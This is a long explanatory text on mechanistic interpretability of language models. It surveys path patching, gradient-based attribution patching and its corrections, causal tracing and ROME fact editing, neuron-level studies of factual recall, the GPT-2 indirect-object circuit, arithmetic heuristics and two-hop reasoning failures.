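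Path patching measures a sender's effect through a chosen receiver by the change in logit difference. Wang and colleagues started with the logits as the receiver, which led them to the name movers. They then took the name movers' queries (the vectors that determine where a head attends) as the receiver and found four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Working backwards like this shows how the components connect as well as which ones matter. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that ordinary patching can't distinguish. In the first, component A affects the answer only through B. In the second, A affects the answer directly, while B reads A's output and boosts the signal. Patching all of A's output gives the same result in both cases, but the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

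Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They write out the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ that add their outputs to a running sum, this gives

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Normally all four copies are the same. To test whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$, the researcher changes only $x_3$. If the output stays the same, the path from $f_0$ to $f_1$ doesn't matter for these inputs, though $f_0$ may still matter through $x_1$.

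They used this to test a standard account of induction heads, in which the heads continue repeated text by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what followed. In a small two-layer model, the paths named in the simplest version of the account explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's predictions. Adding paths through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%. The heads continue repeated text, but they use more information than the account includes.

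Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also warn that the denominator can inflate such percentages. If the damage is so severe that the model becomes confidently wrong, even a poor explanation can score near 100%. Recovery percentages have the same problem.

### Estimating patches from a gradient

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one comes in an earlier layer than the other, and large models have vastly more. Attribution patching avoids running the model once for each patch. Let $M(a)$ be the score of the recipient run as a function of one activation $a$, with everything else that feeds into it unchanged. For a small change, the score moves roughly in a straight line:

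$$M(a_{\text{donor}}) - M(a_{\text{recipient}}) \approx (a_{\text{donor}} - a_{\text{recipient}}) \cdot \nabla_a M(a_{\text{recipient}})$$

The left side is the effect of the patch. The right side uses the activation from each run and the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each number in the activation changes. One backward pass, the procedure used to compute gradients in training, gives the gradient for every activation in the model, so two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every patch. Patching each head of GPT-2 XL separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. Nanda estimates that the gradient method takes about 30,000 times less computation.

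In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, linear estimates of a patch's effect were good for the outputs of individual attention heads but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. Patching either of those changes a large part of the total signal, so the linear approximation no longer holds.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways in which the estimate misses important components. The first involves attention. Suppose a head scores one of two tokens 8 points higher than the other, which gives that token 99.97% of the attention. The curve relating attention to score is almost flat there, so the gradient predicts that a patch lowering the token's score by 10 points will reduce its attention by about 0.3 percentage points. The actual reduction is 88 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient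 only from there on, which takes less compute than two extra runs.

The second problem is cancellation. If a component adds 1.00 to the score directly and subtracts 0.90 through later layers, its true effect is 0.10. Overestimating the second figure by 10% reduces the estimated effect to 0.01, and a researcher would miss the component. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This requires a backward pass for every layer, and it helps less when a researcher averages over many prompts, since the cancellation rarely occurs on all of them.

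They recommend using the estimates as a filter and then actually patching the top candidates. This exposes components that only seemed important, but not ones that the filter missed. To bound the effect of any missed components, they patch random groups of the remaining ones, which works if effects roughly add. In Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the important components with less computation than every other shortcut they tried, and the two fixes improved it further.

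Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give a more general account of the error. With $\delta$ for the difference between the two activations, it is

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the score, which describe how the gradient itself changes. They found that most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network and not from the patched component. Correcting a neuron's estimate with the curvature of that neuron alone produced errors above 750%. The full term costs one more backward pass per component. If the patch is large, they split it into several small steps and correct each one.

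The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
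| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

On the indirect object task, the correction can change which heads a researcher finds. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by real patching, 27th by the uncorrected estimate and 12th by the corrected one. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, even five steps left errors of around half the range, so researchers still need real patches to confirm a map of factual recall based on gradients alone.

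In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) note that the errors for many components tend to have the same sign within one prompt. They therefore run real patches on a small representative sample and shift all the other estimates by the sample's median error. On neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time for real patches of the top candidates. When they took the shift from the top candidates instead of a representative sample, the error rose in eight of nine settings. They also learned a correction for each head from earlier prompts. This reduced the error in average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on the indirect object task in one of them.

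All these corrections bring the estimate closer to the result of patching one component at a time. Even a perfect estimate can therefore miss a loss that is spread across many heads or one that can be reversed only by repairing two components at once.

Automated circuit search depends on the same choices. The ACDC algorithm goes through the connections between components and removes each one whose ablation changes the output by less than a threshold. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the same effects and keeps the connections with the largest ones. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes a later version that combines gradients from several points to make the circuits more faithful. The score, the threshold and the type of ablation all affect which circuit is found and how good it looks. Li and Janson found circuits for the indirect object task that did 84–85%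 less damage than the hand-built one when measured by the older types of ablation, but only 29% less when measured by optimal ablation.

### When the damage is not the researcher's choice

Most of these comparisons use pairs of prompts that a researcher designed. Explaining a real failure raises three further problems.

If a rewording adds or removes a word, the tenth token of one prompt no longer corresponds to the tenth token of the other. For this reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models cope with corrupted inputs, patches only prompts with replaced words or misspellings and excludes pairs whose lengths differ. Its results therefore don't cover dropped words or added distractions, which may impair the model in a different way. Researchers can instead match tokens by role, such as the last token of the subject or of the prompt, but a patch then also carries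 over differences in position. Patching between two versions of a model on the same prompt avoids the problem as long as both versions split text into tokens in the same way.

In a swapped pair, the wrong answer is known in advance, but a failing model may give a different answer that the score ignores. Kramár and colleagues point out that logit difference depends on which wrong answer is chosen, and that this choice may mean little if several continuations are plausible. Suppose an intact model gives "Rome" a logit of 10 and "Paris" 6, while a compressed copy gives "Rome" 7, "Paris" 5 and "the" 9. The logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" has fallen from 4 to 2. A patch that lowers "Paris" to 3 and changes nothing else brings the difference back to 4, which counts as 100% recovery, but the copy still answers "the". Comparing "Rome" with the highest-scoring other token in each run would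 show that the patch had not restored the correct answer.

Testing a patch only on prompts that the original model gets right and the damaged one gets wrong can overstate how much the patch repairs. Suppose there are 200 of these prompts, and a patch restores the right answer on 60 of them, or 30%. If there are another 600 prompts that both models get right, and the same patch breaks 60 of those, overall accuracy has not improved. Some of the 200 will also be borderline cases that almost any disturbance could correct. To find out how many, a researcher can patch in an activation from an unrelated prompt, scaled to make a change of the same size, and count how often the right answer returns.

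## Patching experiments on factual recall

When a language model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", the answer has to come from its weights, because the prompt does not contain it. In their causal tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues mapped the effects of patching and tried to infer from the map which weights stored the answer. Several later studies of recall tested or revised their conclusion.

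### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

They collected 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, and ran the model on each one in three ways.

1. In the intact run, they saved the residual stream at every token after every layer. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0%.
2. In the damaged run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle") before the first layer. The average probability fell to about 8.5%. They repeated this with ten draws of noise for each statement.
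3. In the patched runs, they kept the noise but restored one saved vector at a time, covering every token and layer.

The average gains formed a map with two areas of strong effects. One was at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, where a strong effect is unavoidable. The other was at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. Restoring the vector there after layer 15 raised the probability of the right answer by 8.7 percentage points, out of the 18.6 that the noise had removed, which is a recovery of 47%. (An appendix to the paper gives a lower restored probability, which works out at about 35%.)

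They restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately, in windows of ten neighbouring layers, to see what produced this vector. At the subject's last token, restoring the best MLP window gained 6.6 points, while restoring attention gained only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring a window centred on layer 32 closed about 43% of the gap.

Results for individual statements vary considerably around these averages. When Meng and colleagues picked the best MLP window for each statement, the average probability rose to 23.6%, a recovery of 82%, compared with 35% for the best location shared by all statements. Picking the highest of many values inflates the 82% figure somewhat, but the decisive location also seems to differ from fact to fact. In a prompt about the maker of Windows Media Player, for example, the model relied on the token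 "Windows" rather than the end of the name.

A strong effect at layer 15 does not by itself show that the MLP layers near it look up the fact, so Meng and colleagues ran a further test. They restored a vector at the subject's last token but froze all the MLP outputs at that token at their damaged values. Freezing the later MLP layers should make little difference if the restored vector already contained the fact, but should remove the recovery if those layers still had to look it up. The recovery vanished for vectors from the lowest layers and mostly survived for vectors from higher ones, so the MLP layers in between appear to be essential. Freezing attention instead produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

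This is better evidence about computation than the map itself, but it has a weakness. The frozen layers still add whatever they computed from the noisy subject, and a vector restored early accumulates more of these wrong contributions than one restored late. This build-up could explain some of the transition, although the attention test makes it unlikely that it explains all of it.

Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and outputs remembered properties of it, that these outputs add up over several layers, and that attention later copies the total to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. They found similar maps in smaller GPT-2 models and in two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. These maps all depend on noise, though, and the peak in GPT-2 XL nearly disappeared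 when Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another landmark.

### Editing a fact where tracing finds it

If the middle MLP layers store facts, changing their weights should change the facts the model recalls. Meng and colleagues tested this by building an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, as a memory that returns a stored value vector for a given key vector. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps.

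1. It computes a key $k_*$ for the subject by averaging the layer's internal activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random introductions.
2. It searches by gradient descent for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes the matrix so that the key returns the new value:

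$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys the layer usually receives. The update uses $C$ to disturb other memories as little as possible.

On a test of 10,000 facts, the model edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited sentence is weak evidence for any theory of how the model stores facts. ROME's advantage was that its changes carried over to paraphrases while having little effect on other subjects.

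Meng and colleagues had compared average tracing effects with average editing success, layer by layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison for each fact separately, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. Editing methods normally change its early-to-middle layers, around 4 to 9, but for many of these facts the tracing effect peaked elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If the peak shows where the model stores a fact, an edit at layer 6 should work worse on those facts than on facts whose tracing effect peaks at layer 6.

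For each fact they traced the effect of every layer, restoring five MLP layers at a time, and then edited the fact at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 2% to 99% therefore scores 0.97/0.98, or 0.99. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower rewrite scores (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

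They then measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could predict from the choice of layer alone, and how much more they could predict by adding the tracing effect. For ROME, the layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Inserting a false answer may have been the wrong task to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried four others, some of them designed to be closer to causal tracing. The table gives the percentage of variation explained by the layer alone, and by the layer and tracing effect together, for ROME and for fine-tuning five neighbouring layers.

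| Editing task | ROME, layer only | ROME, with tracing | Fine-tuning, layer only | Fine-tuning, with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 94.7 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Insert the answer the noisy run gave | 29.4 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Erase the true answer | 85.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| Strengthen the true answer | 88.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Force the true answer from a noisy prompt | 42.2 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

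The largest gain, 3.2 percentage points, came from fine-tuning on the last task, which uses the same noisy input as causal tracing. Even in that case, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

ROME's high success rate limits what the first row can show. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the failures at that layer, which left tracing little else to explain. Other measures left more variation for tracing to explain. When Hase and colleagues scored ROME on paraphrased prompts, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, yet adding the tracing effect raised that by just 2.4 percentage points. They found similar results with GPT-2 XL, with another set of facts, and with ablation instead of denoising.

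### Why the best place to edit can be elsewhere

The result does not seem to be due to the model spreading each fact so widely that any edit reaches some of it. Hase and colleagues checked this on the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects, where at most three layers besides the peak had even half the peak's effect. Adding the tracing effect raised the explained variation only from 92.7% to 92.9%.

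Hase and colleagues think it more likely that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 3 points to the logit of "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that ends up adding 8 points to the logit of "Paris" changes the answer without changing the weights that favour "Seattle". ROME searches for a sufficiently strong vector at whichever layer it edits, so it will often find one. In summary, they suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so.

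This is close to the earlier conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, for which the evidence is mixed. Meng and colleagues cited research in which exchanging layers barely changed a model's behaviour. Hase and colleagues leave the question open, but they point to research in which arbitrary swaps did severe damage, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fact can enter the residual stream anywhere.

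The two methods also measure different things. Tracing finds the activations that carry information about the answer when the model processes a prompt, while editing finds weights that can be changed to produce another answer. The activations that carry a fact may come after the weights that supplied it, and changing a weight can change an answer even if that weight never supplied it. The inputs differ too, since tracing measures how the model recovers after noise is added to the subject, while an editor usually works with an intact subject. The last row of the table supports this, since results changed little when only the target answer differed or when the aim was to lower a probability instead of raising it. But the difference in inputs accounts for about three points of variation at most.

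Causal tracing still helped with the coarser choice of which token to edit. On average, ROME works better when it edits at the subject's last token, the position tracing had identified, than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues accept this finding but note that confirming that tracing predicts the best token would require a fact-by-fact comparison.

Successfully repairing a damaged model therefore does not show where the damage was. If compression destroys a model's ability to recall a fact and retraining layer 6 restores it, that layer may be supplying the answer through a different mechanism from the one that compression damaged.

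### Recall as a series of steps

Later work relied less on the idea of a single storage site. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the fact gets from the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they blocked attention between chosen positions in a window of neighbouring layers. They set the attention score for a blocked position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero, so the head gets no information from that position. The rest of the model runs as usual.

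They blocked the last position from reading either the subject or the other words, which express the relation (such as "is in downtown"), and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking the relation did the most harm in earlier layers and blocking the subject did the most harm in later ones. From this and from an analysis of the vectors involved, they described recall in three steps:

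1. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many properties of the subject, whether or not the prompt asks about them.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position.
3. Attention heads at the last position use the relation to extract the right property from the enriched subject.

The first step fits the early site on the tracing map. The third step complicates the claim that MLP layers alone hold the facts, because many of the extracting heads had links between subjects and properties in their own weights. Blocking attention gives more direct evidence about timing than restoring a vector does, since it shows when the last position has to read from the subject. But blocking is a form of noising, so if the last position can get the same information through another token, or in layers outside the blocked window, the measured effect will be smaller than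 the blocked route's normal contribution.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that the extraction step consists of several independent mechanisms. Some heads attend to the subject and raise the logits of many of its attributes, including ones the prompt does not ask for. Others attend to the relation and raise the logits of many answers of the right type. A third group does both, and MLP layers also contribute. These contributions add up to favour the correct answer, so no single mechanism has to identify it.

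An invented example shows how this works for the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of". Suppose the heads that read "Colosseum" as a group add 2 points to both "Italy" and "Rome", and the heads that read "country" as a group add 2 points to both "Italy" and "France". Either group alone leaves its two answers tied. Together they give "Italy" 4 points, and "Rome" and "France" 2 each.

Causal tracing would find only the first group in this mechanism. Noise on "Colosseum" removes that group's contribution, and restoring the right activations brings it back. The second group reads "country" in both runs, so patching its output changes little or nothing, even though the model can't rank "Italy" above "Rome" without it. A researcher would have to damage the relation as well as the subject to see both groups.

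A model's wrong answer can also help show what information the model has lost. In this example, a model that answers "Rome" has probably lost information about the relation, and one that answers "France" has probably lost information about the subject, though both errors lower accuracy by the same amount.

### Tracing facts to neurons

An MLP layer is a coarse unit because it contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by an activation that depends on the input. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons, partly because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs and facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

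Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, revisited these objections in research for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but still readable.

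One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds "John" when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on what activates the neuron did not mention John. In this model, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second number, which can be negative. With the gate open, this neuron's activations are always negative, so it adds the negative of its fixed vector.

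The neuron is interpretable, but it stores neither fact. It supplies a name used in both, much as several games relied on one transistor in the Atari processor. An earlier part of the model must identify the Gospel or the software and activate the neuron. Switching the neuron off might weaken both answers, but the link between the Gospel and its author would remain in the weights that activate it.

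Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates what concepts a model represents at an intermediate layer. A Jacobian is a table of gradients showing how small changes at one point in the network affect another, and the lens averages these gradients over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt this average, and that their improved version more reliably finds the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning. A neuron's label from the lens is therefore an estimate, and switching the neuron off is a useful check on it.

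Many neurons have to change before a fact is lost. This could be because their contributions add up to a large margin, or because the model has alternative routes to the fact, any one of which is enough. Shone and Dunlap describe recall as running through several interpretable paths, which fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first. Measuring the logit difference as each neuron is removed would help to distinguish them.

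Other recent studies also support using neurons as units, though they did not test recall specifically. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as circuits built from features that a separately trained network extracts. Their method estimates effects from gradients, and Zhang and Wang found gradient-based estimates particularly inaccurate when used for patching on factual recall.

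Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected blocks. The model's average prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. That average covers all kinds of text, so the model could have become unable to recall many rarely mentioned facts without raising it much.

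A model can need only a small share of its neurons for each token and still need a large number of them. In a forum post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If recall follows the same trend, tracing a fact neuron by neuron will be harder in larger models, even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

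### Interrupting recall and locating storage

In these experiments, scrambling the subject's tokens, stopping the last position from reading the subject in the later layers, or changing enough of the contributing neurons can each stop a model from recalling a fact. There is also fairly strong evidence that early and middle MLP layers matter at the subject's last token, because the freezing test and the work on attention both support this.

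A more selective experiment would be needed to show where the model stores the fact. A fact links a subject to an answer. If certain weights link the Colosseum to Rome, removing them should leave the model able to recall the Colosseum's age and to name Rome as the capital of Italy. It should also make the answer hard to recover by rewording the question or training the model a little more. Inserting a new answer cannot show where the fact is stored, because the new answer may override a link that still exists. Lowering the probability of the old answer cannot show it either, because the model may have learned only to suppress that answer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge and found that most appeared to hide it rather than remove it.

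## Patching experiments on reasoning

To recall a fact, a model needs one link between a subject and an answer. Reasoning tasks require it to combine several pieces of information, so a wrong answer can result from a missing piece, a failed step, or steps in the wrong order.

### The indirect object circuit

The best-studied circuit for a multi-step task is the one Wang and colleagues found for the Mary and John prompts. It contains 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Together they find the names in the sentence, rule out the one that appears twice, and output the other.

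Wang and colleagues found these heads by path patching backwards from the logits. An earlier head can influence a later head's queries, keys or values. The keys determine what the later head finds at each position, and the values are the content it copies.

| Class | Heads | What they do | Path that revealed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy it to the output | To the logits |
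| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to the same name but lower its score | To the logits |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Read from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name | To the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first | To the S-inhibition heads' values and keys |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first | To the S-inhibition heads' values and keys |
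| Previous token heads | 2 | Pass information about the first "John" to the token after it | To the induction heads' keys |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are gone | To the logits, after removing the name movers |

Path patching shows that a head affects the model's output, but not what the head does. To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

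They also tested whether the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass on the repeated name itself or the position where it first appeared. They patched in these heads' outputs from sentences in which only one of the two was different. With random names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the same names but the first two in reverse order, it fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Position is therefore the stronger signal. This test is more informative than an ordinary recovery figure because varying the donor sentence shows what the patched activation contains.

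Three tests measure how well the circuit explains the behaviour, the first of which is faithfulness. With all the MLP layers left in place, the circuit's heads produced a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance. A smaller version without the negative and backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model, so a high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

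The completeness test removes the same set of heads, $K$, from both the circuit and the whole model, and compares what is left:

$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Here $F$ is the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit and $M$ the model. The gap was small when $K$ was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. To pass the minimality test, each head had to affect the logit difference after some set of other heads was removed. All the heads passed, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1%.

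Completeness is the most relevant of these tests to a lost ability, because it checks whether the circuit predicts what the model will do once part of it stops working. For some combinations of heads, this circuit's prediction is almost entirely wrong.

The circuit did help to predict one failure. It relies on detecting the repeated name, so a prompt that repeats both names should make it fail. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the milk. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of such prompts without the circuit, and that some heads behave differently on these prompts in ways they did not analyse.

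Because the circuit's parts are so well known, researchers have also used it to study damaged models, as in the fine-tuning experiments in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025). But the task is far simpler than what people usually call reasoning, because the answer is already in the prompt and a single rule identifies it. *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (2024) comes closer to studying reasoning. It gives evidence from interventions that the circuits it identifies in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B are necessary and sufficient for simple logic problems.

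### Arithmetic: from operands to result

The answer to an arithmetic question is usually not in the prompt. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) patched activations between questions that differed only in their numbers, such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" In GPT-J, patching had strong effects in the first MLP layer at the number tokens, and in attention layers 11–18 and MLP layers around layer 20 at the last token.

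A strong effect at the last token could mean that a layer carries the original numbers or that it carries their sum. Stolfo and colleagues separated these possibilities with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A patch between them changes the numbers but not the result. The later MLP layers at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLP layers when the result could change, but 4.4% when it was held constant. The pattern of attention effects barely changed. It appears that attention carries the numbers to the end of the prompt and that the later MLP layers then add the result. Three other models showed the same pattern.

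These layers had much less influence on other tasks. Their share was 8.7% when the model only had to repeat a number from the prompt and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact. They also became more important as a model learned. When Stolfo and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on questions with three numbers, its accuracy reached about 40% and these layers' share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%.

### Many rules instead of one algorithm

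In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that the later MLP layers do something much less orderly than the column addition that children learn. They first used patching to find a circuit for prompts such as "226 - 68 =" in Llama3-8B, which was 96% faithful on average. They then patched individual neurons and found that about 200 per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough for nearly all of this performance.

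Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the top neurons to a rule of this kind, which they call a heuristic. The right answer gets the highest score because more of the active heuristics boost it than boost any other number.

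Suppose three heuristics are active on 226 − 68, each adding 1 point to every number that fits it. The first supports results from 150 to 180, the second results ending in 8, and the third results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The right answer, 158, gets 3 points, and no other number gets more than 2. Removing the first heuristic leaves 158 tied with numbers such as 128 and 188, and removing the second leaves it tied with numbers such as 152. In either case, the scores no longer single out 158, although two of the three heuristics still work.

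In the real model, switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from a starting accuracy of 95%. The remaining heuristics were often still enough to produce the correct answer. Accuracy fell much further when Nikankin and colleagues switched off neurons from several heuristics relevant to the same prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

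This makes it hard to trace a loss of arithmetic to one place. If compression slightly weakens hundreds of these neurons, restoring any one of them will usually do little, as in the example of the forty heads. Restoring the whole output of the later MLP layers would not locate the loss either, because that output already contains the result. The relevant neurons also vary from prompt to prompt, and about 45% of the neurons important for each operation are not important for the other three. A model could therefore lose some subtractions while keeping others and most of its addition, and two wrong answers could have different causes.

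Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The failed prompts had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons together gave slightly less support to the right answer. The evidence is limited because the difference was small and the sample modest, but it suggests that even ordinary mistakes come from weak combined support rather than a missing part.

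*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar view by studying how models close nested brackets in code. It found that many components make their own predictions, and that errors occur when unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. One attention head in CodeLlama-7b was almost always right, while the full model averaged 96%. Multiplying the outputs of the most reliable components by a factor between 1.1 and 2 raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%. On an arithmetic task, the same method gave gains of up to about 20%. This method is steering, not patching, but it raises the same problem of interpretation. Strengthening a component that already works can correct the answer, so a successful intervention on a component doesn't show that the component was faulty.

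### Two facts in the right order

A model may know that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono was Lennon's spouse, yet fail to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such failures in six models. They kept only questions for which the model answered each half correctly on its own, and excluded those it could answer by a shortcut, such as guessing Yoko Ono from the word "Imagine" alone.

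They first looked for Lennon, the intermediate answer, at the last token of "Imagine". They copied the vector there into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe what the vector represents, and checked whether the description named Lennon. This method found the intermediate answer in 41–78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer typically appeared in later layers, at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 8 on average and the final answer at layer 17.

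This order suggests an explanation for the failures. If early layers hold the knowledge needed to get from Lennon to Ono, but the model identifies Lennon only after those layers have run, it cannot use that knowledge. In four of the six models, the intermediate answer appeared later on failed questions than on successful ones, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

Biran and colleagues tested the idea with back-patching. They ran a prompt the model had answered incorrectly and saved a vector from a later layer. They then ran the same prompt again and inserted the vector at the same token in an earlier layer, so that the model could process it with layers it had already passed through. The table shows the percentage of incorrectly answered questions for which at least one choice of source and target layer gave the right answer.

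| Model | Patching the last token of the first entity ("Imagine") | Patching the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.3 | 57.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66.3 | 56.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 63.2 | 61.8 |

Most patching experiments copy activations from a run that contains the right answer. Back-patching copies them from the failed run itself, so the patch can't add anything the model had not computed from that prompt. A successful back-patch is therefore unusually good evidence that the model had the necessary knowledge but did not apply it in time.

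However, the percentages are less impressive than they look, because a model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs of source and target layers, and a single success among them is enough. Some successes may come merely from disturbing the model. The method also isn't a practical repair, because nobody knows in advance which pair of layers will work. Biran and colleagues expect that asking the model to write out its steps would be far more effective.

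*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, a study by the research group EleutherAI of how much information models can store, supports their explanation. It found that transformers seem to have to learn each fact twice to answer two-step questions without writing anything down, but only once if they write out the intermediate step. This would be expected if the second step needed its own copy of the fact in later layers.

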